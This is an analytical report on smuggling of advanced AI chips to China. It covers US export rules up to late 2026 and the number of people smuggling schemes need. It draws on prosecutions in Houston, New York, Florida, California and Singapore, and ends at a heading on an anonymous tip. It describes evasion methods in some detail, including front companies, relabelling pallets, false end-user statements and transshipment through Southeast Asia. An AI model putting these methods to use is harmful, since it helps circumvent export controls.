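# AI chip smuggling networks: how many parties they need and who can expose them

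## Export controls on AI chips and the argument that smuggling networks are fragile

AI chip smuggling is the shipment of advanced US-designed processors to China without the export licence that US law requires. The United States introduced the licence requirement in October 2022. Prosecutors have since charged people with moving chips through Southeast Asia, Taiwan and warehouses inside the United States, and some of those people have pleaded guilty. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reported. Huang could not or would not tell the senators how many, according to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

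Smuggling AI chips into China involves a customer there who wants the chips, a buyer who lies about where they are going, and the warehouse workers and carriers who move them. Any of these people could report the scheme, which is the reason for thinking it must be fragile. Whether it is fragile depends partly on facts about the goods and the law, such as which sales need permission and what a seller asks a buyer.

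### Chips, baseboards and servers

The controlled goods are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia introduced in 1999 for computer games. GPUs do a very large number of calculations at once, which also makes them suitable for training and running AI models, as ABC News explains in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia's Hopper generation includes the H100 and the stronger H200, and its later Blackwell chips are more powerful than both.

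Buyers of AI equipment usually get GPUs on baseboards, which are circuit boards that connect up to eight GPUs, or in servers, which are complete computers built around a baseboard. One order in a Houston smuggling case, which The Wire China reconstructed from court papers, was for 300 baseboards carrying 2,400 H100 and H200 chips. It came to $55.6 million, or about $185,000 a baseboard and $23,000 a chip. A few pallets can therefore hold several million dollars' worth of equipment. But leading AI companies train their models on hundreds of thousands of chips, and even 100,000 would take more than forty orders of that size.

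### How the rules changed between October 2022 and the end of 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, released the first rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced computing chips and computers that contain them, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The licence requirement for China extends to "reexports", meaning shipments from one foreign country to another, so a server that reached Malaysia lawfully still needs a US licence before anyone sends it on to China. The government restricts these chips because they could add significantly to another country's military potential, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a press release on an indictment of March 2026.

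A rule based only on destination lets a Chinese company buy through a subsidiary in another country. BIS addressed this in November 2023 by requiring a licence to supply any company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company operates, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. A seller could ship to a genuinely Singaporean company without a licence but would need one for a Chinese-owned company with a Singapore address, and the two can look much alike on paper.

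For a year the rules were less clear. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes that announcement as an opening for sales to Chinese companies' overseas units, with no clear record of how many chips were sold this way. But in guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that the headquarters requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had never suspended the requirement. A clerk or junior salesperson who saw such a sale during that year would have had some trouble recognising it as a crime.

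On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, and its competitor AMD the comparable MI325X, to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up the Houston ring, which had dealt in H200s among other chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, BIS had reviewed applications for these chips under a "presumption of denial", meaning applicants should expect refusal. It now reviews them case by case if the chip has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a score that combines the speed of a chip's calculations with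 the length of the numbers it works on. The exporter must also certify that US customers will not wait longer as a result, keep shipments to China at or below half of its US volume for the product, and have an independent American laboratory test samples from each shipment.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China under licence in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company gave no reason, but Beijing had been restricting imports, and some 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. Chinese companies have less reason to pay smugglers for H200s when they can get them lawfully. This does not apply to Blackwell chips, because BIS still presumes denial of export licences for them.

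The most recent change is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. (Following an executive order, it uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence".) The first part covers renting. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully use chips in a foreign data centre that it could not lawfully buy. Exporters now need a licence when they know that the chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that will provide Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP. About 570 chips at the January limit of 21,000 TPP each would reach this threshold. Morrison Foerster's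 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that sites operating as one over a network count together, and that data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The second part, as the press had reported, requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion in these countries, meaning that controlled goods go to a buyer or country other than the one declared to the seller or the authorities. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting. Before this, a shipment to Malaysia or Singapore did not by itself raise a licensing question. Prosecutors in a Los Angeles case made that point about boxes labelled for those two countries, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace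 Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

The table gives the position at the end of 2026 for chips above the control thresholds.

| Sale | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| H200 or similar, from the United States to an end user in China | Yes; BIS decides case by case |
| Blackwell or other more powerful chip to China | Yes; BIS presumes denial |
| Any of these chips sent on to China from a third country | Yes; BIS presumes denial |
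| Any of these chips to a Chinese company's unit in a third country | Yes; BIS presumes denial |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil | Yes, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States |
| Data centre in any country renting more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies | Yes; BIS decides case by case |
| Chinese-owned company inside the United States | No |

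The last row describes a gap that McGuire considers a loophole. A sale within the United States is not an export, no matter who owns the buyer, and the licence requirement applies only when someone sends the goods abroad.

### A lawful sale from designer to data centre

Suppose a Malaysian company with a real data centre wants forty servers, each with eight H200 chips. Nvidia designs the H200, and TSMC, a contract manufacturer, makes it in Taiwan. A Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that Nvidia sells mainly through partners and relies on them to help keep sales within the rules, so the Malaysian company will probably never deal with Nvidia directly.

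The partner is often a server maker, such as Lenovo or Super Micro. The Lenovo unit that sells this kind of equipment brought in $17.7 billion in 2025, about a fifth of the company's revenue. The March 2026 indictment, which does not charge Super Micro, describes a common route for Super Micro's servers: assembly in the United States, shipment to the company's facilities in Taiwan, and delivery from there to a buyer in Southeast Asia. A server maker may also sell to a distributor or reseller instead of directly to the data centre. It then knows only what that intermediary passes on about the end user, the organisation that will run the chips.

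Before the order goes through, the seller's compliance team asks who the end user is. Guidance that BIS published in May 2025 recommends that sellers check when the customer was founded, who owns it, and whether its data centre can run the equipment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted industry guidance on preventing diversion*. If a customer fails these checks, the seller may place it under a compliance hold, which blocks further sales. Since November 2026 the Malaysian order has also needed a licence, so BIS can ask the same questions before anything ships.

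A freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport, then collects the goods. In the Houston case, an international logistics company picked up baseboards at Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them out. The forwarder needs a consignee, an address and a description of the goods, but has no particular need to know how the servers will be used a year later. The data centre at the destination installs the servers. The seller may later send auditors to count them, as Super Micro did with one large customer in August 2025, and Commerce Department inspectors may also visit.

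The seller therefore has at least two chances to learn who the end user is, once when the customer orders and again at any audit. Both times it starts with the customer's account, and it can catch a lie only if that account conflicts with something it can check for itself. The end user's identity may matter even less in a domestic sale. Lenovo told The Wire China that the Houston transaction was a standard domestic sale to a customer that had falsified its identity and paperwork. Nothing in the court papers suggests that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

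Smugglers use the same supply chain as legal buyers but hide who the end user is. They usually do this through a front company, which poses as the end user but buys for someone else (court papers also say "pass-through company"). A broker may match the hidden buyer with the front company and the seller. The goods are then often transshipped, meaning they move through a third country on the way to their real destination. Everyone else in the chain can do their ordinary jobs.

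### Collusion, defection and the five premises

Collusion is a secret agreement among several parties to break or get round a rule, in which each depends on the others to keep quiet. It involves only witting participants, who know that the goods are being diverted or deliberately avoid finding out. A witting participant defects by revealing the scheme to the authorities, the seller or the press. An honest warehouse worker who reports a suspicious label has not defected, because the worker was not part of the agreement. Such a report may damage the smugglers just as much as a defection, but it has different causes, and a policy that encourages one may do little to encourage the other.

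Nvidia has itself argued that the trade is precarious. Its spokesperson told The Wire China that data centres are "massive and complex systems, making any smuggling extremely difficult and risky". That is mainly a point about engineering. The argument from collusion is about people, and it needs five premises:

1. Diversion at scale needs several separate parties.
2. Enough of those parties know what is going on.
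3. Some of them gain more by reporting than by staying silent.
4. They have someone safe to report to.
5. A report stops the scheme, and replacements do not simply absorb the loss.

The first premise is not enough on its own, because having many participants endangers a smuggling scheme only if each of them has a real chance of reporting it. Suppose a scheme has *n* participants who know about the smuggling, and each independently has a probability *p* of reporting it within a year. The probability that nobody reports it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 5 per cent, a scheme with five such participants has a 77 per cent chance of going unreported for the year, and a scheme with twenty has a 36 per cent chance. If *p* is 0.5 per cent, the chance for the scheme with twenty rises to about 90 per cent.

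The second premise determines *n*. A scheme may employ forty people, only four of whom know that it is smuggling chips, and its organisers have good reason to keep that number small. The third and fourth premises determine *p*. A participant who reports the scheme gives up an income and may be confessing to a crime. Competition authorities address this problem by offering leniency to the first member of a cartel to come forward. The choice is also different for a broker in Shenzhen than for a warehouse manager in New Jersey.

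The formula also assumes that each person's chance of talking is independent of the others', which is probably its least realistic assumption. Relatives or old business partners may all keep quiet for the same reason, so including another of them adds hardly any risk. One arrest can also make everyone else more likely to talk, if each expects somebody else to talk first.

Unlike the others, the fifth premise concerns what happens after a defection. Investigators may close a front company and seize its stock while the buyer in China places the same order through someone else. The trade as a whole can therefore be durable even if individual schemes are fragile.

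The evidence is also limited because every prosecuted scheme was discovered, so these cases cannot by themselves show how often smuggling schemes fail. Court records are much better at showing how many parties a scheme needed, which of them knew about the smuggling, and what exposed it. The following sections use these records to test the five premises, beginning with the number of parties.

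## Counting the parties in schemes run from the United States

The parties in a smuggling scheme are hard to count because one person can own three companies and a dozen people can share one role. Roles, firms and people are therefore best counted separately. The number of people matters most to the argument that these schemes are fragile, since only people can report anything. Counting roles helps show how small a scheme could be and still work. The number of firms is less useful because a smuggler can register another company without involving anyone else who could talk.

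A role is essential if the chips could not reach the customer unless somebody filled it. An illegal export from the United States has five:

- a buyer on paper, who places the order and tells the seller who the end user supposedly is
- a money channel, which gets the customer's payment to that buyer
- a carrier
- a customs declarer, since US law requires the exporter or its agent to file an electronic declaration for any export worth $2,500 or more, and an H100 baseboard costs about seventy times that
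- a customer in China, who may run the chips or resell them

There must be a seller too, but the seller may be the victim of the deception.

One person can fill several of these roles. A buyer who takes payment directly from the customer and files the customs declaration himself needs only an ordinary carrier, which has no reason to know what the boxes are for. Apart from the seller, that scheme has three parties, and only the buyer and the customer knowingly take part. Other steps, such as changing labels or renting warehouses, may lower the risk of getting caught, but chips can reach China without them.

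A count of people should include everyone who did work for the scheme, whether or not they understood it, but not the staff of deceived sellers, carriers and warehouses who were doing their ordinary jobs. Court papers often identify people only by a label or a screen name, and two labels may refer to the same person, so some counts have to be ranges.

### Hao Global's first two shipments

Operation Gatekeeper is the federal investigation of the Houston ring. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) reports that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, had kept a company, Hao Global, dormant since 2014 and began using it in October 2024. Hao Global agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160,815,000. The US attorney in Houston, Nicholas Ganjei, said the company had "virtually no assets or resources", according to KEDT (2025). Hsu paid for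 the chips with more than $50 million in transfers from companies and individuals with ties to China.

The $160 million figure is the value of the chips Hao Global agreed to buy. Investigators believe that about $50 million worth reached China and that they stopped about $100 million more, according to Click2Houston.

The first transaction needed few people. According to The Wire China, Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million, and Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States. The real customer was a company in Shenzhen. In November 2024, the logistics company that had collected the baseboards flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

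Hsu was the buyer on paper, the Shenzhen company was the customer, and the logistics company was the carrier. Either Hao Global or a forwarder acting for it had to file the customs declaration. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* adds that Hsu received business leads from Chinese companies looking for GPUs. The scheme therefore didn't need a broker. Up to 480 H100s reached Hong Kong through a scheme in which as few as two people, Hsu and someone at the customer, had to know the truth.

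The parties who moved the money are harder to count. Two Chinese companies paid Hao Global through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan. Someone had to control an account in each place, but the same person or company could have controlled several, and an account holder who forwarded a payment may not have known what it was for.

The customer for the second order was Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong. The Wire China found signs that a Shenzhen company called Shengda controls it, including a Shengda email address used to register Fortune Global's website. Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on the $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards. Hsu and Lenovo split the order into three transactions, starting with 32 baseboards in February. This time Hsu named an AI company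 in Thailand as the end user.

BIS agents detained that shipment in Atlanta. Its shipping information was "incorrect and misclassified", according to CyberScoop, which suggests that a check of the documents exposed it, although an informant could have prompted the check. The essential roles and the rough number of parties were the same as in November, but of the two shipments, only this one was stopped.

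### The New York warehouses

After Atlanta, Hsu turned to a network of warehouses around New York City, which two BIS special agents described in sworn affidavits. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) sets out the evidence against Benlin Yuan, who ran a data centre services company in Virginia. A separate document, also titled *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), sets out the evidence against Fanyue Gong, who owned a small technology company in Brooklyn. Both men have pleaded not guilty, and the account of their conduct is an allegation.

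A load that Hao Global had bought from Lenovo reached one of the New York warehouses on 15 March 2025. A US logistics company received the goods, stored them and stacked them on pallets, following instructions from a logistics company in China. The Chinese company's orders listed the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets but left out the usual description of the contents. Workers known as "engineers" then came, supposedly to test the equipment, and covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Trucks took the pallets to a New York shipping company.

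The shipping company filed export declarations that described the cargo as adapters and gave a freight facility near Toronto as the final destination. O'Neill found a bill of lading from the same week in March for 23 relabelled items consigned to the Hong Kong logistics company that The Wire China identifies as Fortune Global. The declarations listed a Colorado company as the exporter. Agents who went to its address found a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company.

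Hsu's chain had therefore gained five firms within weeks: the Chinese logistics company, the US one, the shipping company, the Colorado company and Gong's business. It had gained many more people than firms. Gong organised the relabelling through a group chat with 20 to 30 members. The chat's name translates as "stick labels in warehouses", and members used it to post warehouse addresses, arrange lifts and send photographs of finished work. One worker told agents that Gong had paid him in cash or by cheque for four or five jobs.

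On 29 April 2025 Gong told the group that there would be 60 units to label, apparently baseboards, and by that evening a member reported that all 60 were done. At the price Hao Global had paid for its first baseboards, they were worth nearly $11 million. Labour of this kind is cheap compared with the goods, so smugglers have little financial reason to limit the number of workers.

The 20 to 30 people in the chat did not all work for Hsu. Fox dates the Hong Kong company's smuggling to at least November 2023, eleven months before Hao Global's first order, and bills of lading in the New Jersey warehouse pointed to a Massachusetts retailer as another source of equipment. Hsu seems to have become one customer of an existing service. Counting the whole chat as Hsu's therefore overstates how many people one buyer needs, although the service still needed people to run it.

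The service also created a new kind of witness. The carrier in November 2024 had moved closed boxes, but in the warehouse, workers opened them on someone else's premises. On at least one occasion, a representative of the US logistics company watched the engineers at work, saw that everything bore the name Nvidia, and took photographs. The smugglers hid the goods from customs through work that a warehouse operator could see, and the operator owed them nothing beyond a commercial contract.

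### How agents reached the warehouse

On 10 May 2025 agents interviewed that representative and learned that 14 pallets bound for the New York shipping company were in a New Jersey warehouse, another 26 were on the way, and two engineers would come on 12 May. Fox and O'Neill both write elsewhere in their affidavits that agents "received information" about pallets in that warehouse on or about 10 May. The Wire China considered it unclear who had tipped them off. The interview was probably the source, since the date and the contents match, but neither of them says whether the representative or the agents made contact first.

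Both affidavits refer to agents who were already investigating by then, and BIS had detained Hsu's shipment in Atlanta three months earlier. Neither affidavit explains what first drew investigators' attention.

An undercover agent who spoke Mandarin visited the warehouse on 12 May and watched two engineers change labels. When the agent asked why, one said it was for "export purposes" and added that they should probably not discuss the problems with exporting. The next day agents removed more than $30 million worth of equipment.

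### The $1 million "ransom"

The smugglers thought the undercover agent had stolen the goods. A man connected to the Hong Kong company began negotiating with the agent on 20 May and agreed to pay $1 million, about 3 per cent of the goods' value, to get them back. He wanted someone to inspect them first.

According to Fox, Yuan became involved on 21 May, when an executive at his company's Beijing parent added him to a group chat about recovering the goods. The chat also included a second executive from the parent and representatives of the Hong Kong and Shenzhen companies. Fox says Yuan supplied the names of six inspectors, at least four of them employees of his company. The inspectors opened and counted the boxes on 27 May while undercover agents watched, and the smugglers wired the money to a bank account that the government had set up in Houston. Three trucks came for the cargo the next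 morning. BIS agents arrived and detained it, and a member of the chat wrote, "dissolve this group chat. Delete everyone."

Yuan allegedly joined the conspiracy eleven days after agents had learned about the pallets. Neither he nor the inspectors helped move that cargo before the government took it, so they should not be counted among the people needed to move it. Their involvement shows that a scheme can add people after it has gone wrong. To recover the goods, the Hong Kong company needed people in the United States who could travel to New Jersey, show a driving licence and recognise a baseboard, and it had to borrow them from a business partner.

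At least one of the people brought in this way, an employee of Yuan's company, agreed to provide information after law enforcement approached him. Fox calls him CW-1 (cooperating witness 1). On 28 May CW-1 told agents that a separate consignment of Nvidia GPUs was in the company's office in Sterling, Virginia. He photographed the boxes. A man connected to the Shenzhen company then asked him to remove the labels. He did so and later gave them to the agents.

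That consignment was 85 older A100 GPUs worth about $663,000. A Singapore company had bought the GPUs from the Massachusetts retailer and shipped them in the name of a second Colorado company, using the address of Yuan's company. A Shenzhen logistics firm arranged transport to a New Jersey warehouse whose staff said that it handled only imports. The packing slip named a German company as the recipient. After agents visited the warehouse, new papers named a company in Taipei instead, and a freight forwarder booked the flight. In all, nine firms handled the consignment or appeared in its papers, if the warehouse is separate from the Shenzhen logistics firm. Hsu's first shipment was worth sixteen times as much but needed about half as many firms, not counting whoever passed on the money. The number of parties evidently depends less on the value of the goods than on how much cover the smugglers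 think they need.

Many of these firms had no staff of their own. A man whom Fox calls Co-conspirator-1, an employee of the Shenzhen company, had registered the German company at the German consulate in China with his own passport. He was also the contact on shipping documents for the first Colorado company. In a memo on how to answer BIS, the smugglers described the second Colorado company as "actually a shell company that cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny". They considered building a simple website for it.

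### Thirty or more people, three of them charged

Fox and O'Neill refer to sixteen firms by labels such as "Houston Company-1", including Lenovo and other businesses that they do not accuse of anything. The count leaves out several firms that they mention only in passing, such as the Taipei company and the payment intermediaries. At least four of the sixteen (Hao Global, the two Colorado companies and the German one) were little more than names.

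An estimated 30 to 48 people worked for the scheme. The upper figure is based on 30 members of the labelling chat, including Gong, plus Hsu, Yuan, five numbered co-conspirators, four unidentified members of the group chats in Fox's affidavit, six inspectors and CW-1. The lower figure is based on 20 members of the labelling chat and as much overlap as seems plausible: the three co-conspirators from the Hong Kong and Shenzhen companies and the four unidentified users all belonged to that chat, and CW-1 was one of the inspectors. Either figure could be off by a few people, since some members of the labelling chat may never have handled a box.

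Prosecutors have charged three people and one company in Gatekeeper, and the Super Micro case also has three defendants. The three people charged in Gatekeeper are between one in ten and one in sixteen of those involved. Geography probably explains much of the gap between the number charged and the number involved. Two of the numbered co-conspirators appear to be based in China, and the other three work for companies there. The worker who spoke to the undercover agent was arrested on 29 May 2025, but for entering the United States unlawfully. The number of defendants is therefore a poor measure of a scheme's size, which matters in cases where outsiders have little information beyond the charges.

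Hsu's first shipment suggests that the scheme could have run with far fewer people, since it needed only two witting participants and some ordinary commercial services. But Hsu used much the same method in February 2025 and lost the shipment. If BIS had begun to look harder at Nvidia equipment leaving the country, relabelling may have become close to essential for anyone who wanted to continue, and relabelling takes more people. Two shipments are too few to settle this, but they suggest that the number of people a scheme needs is not fixed and that enforcement can raise it.

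Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on 10 October 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison and remained free on bond until sentencing, which was set for 18 February 2026. Agents arrested Yuan on 28 November 2025 and Gong on 3 December. In early 2026 both were facing a jury trial in Houston. Yuan faces up to 20 years in prison and Gong up to ten.

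### ALX Solutions, Janford Realtor and Earthmade Computer

The other schemes run from the United States appear smaller. Prosecutors allege that ALX Solutions, a California company, made at least 21 shipments to Singapore and Malaysia. Repeat shipments add no parties if the same people handle each one, but they give carriers and customs officers more chances to notice something. If each shipment had an independent 3 per cent chance of being exposed by an inspection, the chance of all 21 escaping would be about 53 per cent. A scheme with very few participants can therefore still be vulnerable to exposure if it has to make enough shipments, even if every participant stays loyal.

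Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, never took part in a property deal. Its owners, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, allegedly used it as a front to buy Nvidia GPUs and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes four export attempts. The first two delivered 400 A100s between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. The group allegedly received more than $3.89 million in transfers from China.

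The other two defendants are Jing Chen, who allegedly helped find customers in China, and Brian Raymond, whose electronics company in Alabama allegedly supplied some of the chips. *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) reports that the indictment also refers to unnamed co-conspirators who bought GPUs with Ho, and to at least one other US company. The scheme therefore involved at least six people and three firms, besides the customers and whoever handled the goods in Malaysia and Thailand.

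Lenovo, the seller in Hsu's case, says that Hsu deceived it, whereas prosecutors say that Raymond supplied GPUs knowing that they were for illegal export. A complicit seller will not question who the customer is, but he is one more person who could confess, and he probably has a lot to lose. Using such a seller replaces the risk of a compliance check with the risk that he defects, and it is not obvious which is larger.

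The Justice Department announced the four arrests in November 2025 but did not disclose what had first alerted investigators. At the time, the charges against all four were unproven, and each export violation carried a maximum of 20 years in prison.

The Earthmade Computer case is the largest of these by value and has the fewest defendants. On 1 October 2026 agents arrested the company's owner, Greg Lui, on three counts of an indictment that accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026). CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) reports that the alleged purchases and shipments took place in 2023 and 2024. The servers allegedly travelled through Malaysia and Singapore under false paperwork, according to Uko's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*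 (2026).

Lui is the only defendant in the $300 million case, but the scheme would have needed other people, so the case is weak evidence against the idea that large-scale diversion needs many parties. One of the counts is conspiracy, which requires an agreement between at least two people, and someone would have had to receive the servers in the two countries they passed through and send them on. The Gatekeeper affidavits show how many people can be involved in a case with only a few defendants.

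An FBI official thanked partners in government and the "private sector" for their help with the Earthmade investigation. A seller or carrier may therefore have reported the scheme, or may only have given agents records when asked. The arrest came at least 21 months after the end of the period covered by the charges, so any early report did not lead quickly to a public case.

The table counts Hsu's first shipment separately, because it comes closest to the minimum. The figures for firms include honest ones.

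| Scheme | Roles described | Firms | People who did its work | People charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global's first shipment | The five essential roles, with a deceived seller | 4, plus payment intermediaries | 2 or more | 1 (pleaded guilty) |
| Operation Gatekeeper as a whole | The five essential roles, plus storage, relabelling, inspection and recovery of seized goods | 16 or more | About 30 to 48 | 3 (1 pleaded guilty, 2 not guilty) |
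| Janford Realtor | Buyer on paper, money from China, customers, and a seller accused of knowing | 3 or more | 6 or more | 4 |
| Earthmade Computer | Buyer on paper, false paperwork, transit through third countries | 1 or more | 2 or more | 1 |

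## Front companies in Singapore and Malaysia

Alan Hsu, the Texas businessman in the Houston case, bought chips inside the United States and then had to get them out of the country. A front company in Singapore can leave the exporting to the server maker, because until November 2026 sellers needed no licence to ship advanced chips to a genuinely Singaporean buyer. Prosecutors in Singapore allege that, between November 2023 and February 2025, several people lied to Dell, Super Micro and Asus about who would run the servers they were buying. They have charged five people and six companies, and the cases were pending in mid-November 2026.

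Nvidia's customers use Singapore as a centre for invoicing sales to other countries, according to The Standard. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's billings in one quarter of 2024, but goods physically delivered there made up less than 1 per cent of the company's revenue, as Tan reported in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (2026). A clerk would therefore have had little reason to question an order from Singapore just because the equipment was going elsewhere.

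### The Aperia Group

The main defendants ran the Aperia Group, which consists of Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech and Aperia Cloud Services (II). Alan Wei Zhaolun was chief executive of Aperia International, Jenny Lim was chief financial officer and Aaron Woon Guo Jie was head of sales, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). The three allegedly told Dell's Singapore branch that Aperia International would be the end user of the servers it was buying.

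In July 2026 the police extended the allegation to include Super Micro, Asus and the other two Aperia companies (Singapore Police Force, *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges*, 2026). Wei, Lim and Woon now face eight fraud charges each. Aperia International faces five charges, Aperia Cloud Services (II) faces two and A-Speed Infotech faces one (Alkhatib, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or any of the three suppliers of wrongdoing, according to The Edge Singapore.

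Malay Mail reported in June 2025 that the case involved an estimated US$390 million. Prosecutors brought most of the charges later, so the figure may not match the value of the trade now before the court.

The money-laundering charges give some idea of how the officers divided the proceeds. Wei allegedly put about S$38 million (roughly US$30 million) from the fraud towards a house worth about S$55 million, which he bought between July and October 2024. He also allegedly received about S$3.2 million of criminal proceeds in his personal bank accounts, and Lim and Woon about S$1 million each in theirs. The police have barred anyone from selling the house and have seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

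If these sums are right, Wei received at least 38 times as much as either colleague. Yet all three face the same maximum of 20 years in prison for each fraud charge. That would seem to have given Lim and Woon more reason than Wei to report the scheme, although a salary or hope of promotion could also have kept them quiet.

Wei and the three companies are contesting all the charges. Their lawyers said that the transactions had to comply with the rules of several jurisdictions, and asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account. Changing US rules could explain a mistake about whether a sale needed a licence, but they could less easily explain a false answer about who would run the servers.

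### Luxuriate Your Life

Li Ming, a Chinese national, allegedly controlled a much simpler front company called Luxuriate Your Life. The Singapore Police Force says he told Super Micro twice in November 2023 that the company would hold the servers and lease them to others. He also allegedly posed as an employee of the company. Li and the company each face two fraud charges, and Li faces a third charge for knowingly helping to run the business for a fraudulent purpose.

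Li's two remaining charges allege that he helped someone get into another company's bank account without authority and encouraged a director of another company to neglect his duties. Malay Mail reports that the account was at the Singapore bank OCBC and was used for transactions involving Luxuriate Your Life. The second charge suggests that the director was a nominee, someone who holds the title and signs the papers but leaves the business to others.

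Police investigated Li together with the Aperia officers, but the conspiracy charges name only Wei, Lim and Woon. Li may have run a separate scheme that happened to use one of the same suppliers, which would mean there were at least two smaller networks instead of one large one. Three senior officers allegedly knew about the Aperia scheme, while Li may have been the only person who knew the whole of his scheme.

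### Superphi and NJ Global Financial

On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two companies that had bought servers from Aperia International. Shi was a director of one, Superphi, and chief operating officer of the other, NJ Global Financial. The companies allegedly acquired 917 servers in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). Superphi faces six charges, NJ Global Financial 35 and Shi all 41. The servers were worth more than US$100 million, according to Boult's *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case* (2026).

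Prosecutors have charged Shi with money laundering instead of fraud. They treat the servers as the proceeds of Aperia International's alleged lies to its suppliers, and say the buyers had "reasonable grounds to believe" this. They may therefore be able to convict Shi without proving that he knew this for certain. A buyer further down the chain who asks no questions still risks a sentence of up to ten years for each charge.

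### Who signed, paid or looked away

An illegal export from the United States needs one customs declaration. The Singapore route needed at least two, because the server makers shipped the servers to Singapore and someone then exported them to Malaysia. It also involved more companies in the resale. Prosecutors have charged six firms, and the three suppliers bring the total to nine, not counting carriers, the recipients in Malaysia or the final customers.

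The table lists the people whose part the charges describe or imply, including some who may have done nothing wrong.

| Person | Part in the trade | Charged? | What this person could have reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei, chief executive | Allegedly agreed on the false statements | Yes; contests the charges | The whole Aperia scheme |
| Lim, chief financial officer | Allegedly agreed on the false statements | Yes | The false statements, and probably the payments on both sides |
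| Woon, head of sales | Allegedly agreed on the false statements | Yes | The false statements, and probably the real buyers |
| Li, controller of Luxuriate Your Life | Allegedly lied to Super Micro about himself and the company | Yes | His own scheme |
| Director of another company | Allegedly neglected his duties with Li's encouragement | Not named | Who really ran the company |
| User of the bank account | Allegedly got into it without authority | Not named | Li's request and some of the payments |
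| Shi, officer of two buyers | Allegedly consented to 41 purchases | Yes | The resale, and whoever bought next |
| Staff at Dell, Super Micro and Asus | Took the orders and accepted the end-user statements | Not accused | Answers that did not fit the customer |
| Freight and customs agents | Moved and declared the goods in Singapore and Malaysia | Not named | Where the servers went next |

A finance chief probably sees more of the business than anyone else below the chief executive. The accounts show money coming in from a customer and going out to a supplier, and a company that sells its servers soon after buying them is plainly not their end user. The scheme would have been difficult to run if Lim was honest and attentive. An organiser therefore has to either recruit the finance chief, which adds another person who knows about the scheme, or keep the finance chief from seeing the accounts.

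By contrast, a nominee director who only neglected his duties would have little to fear from confessing, since Li's charge over the director carries at most 12 months in prison or a fine of S$5,000. But he might also have little to confess, because a nominee director is useful precisely because he does not ask what the company is doing.

### The anonymous tip

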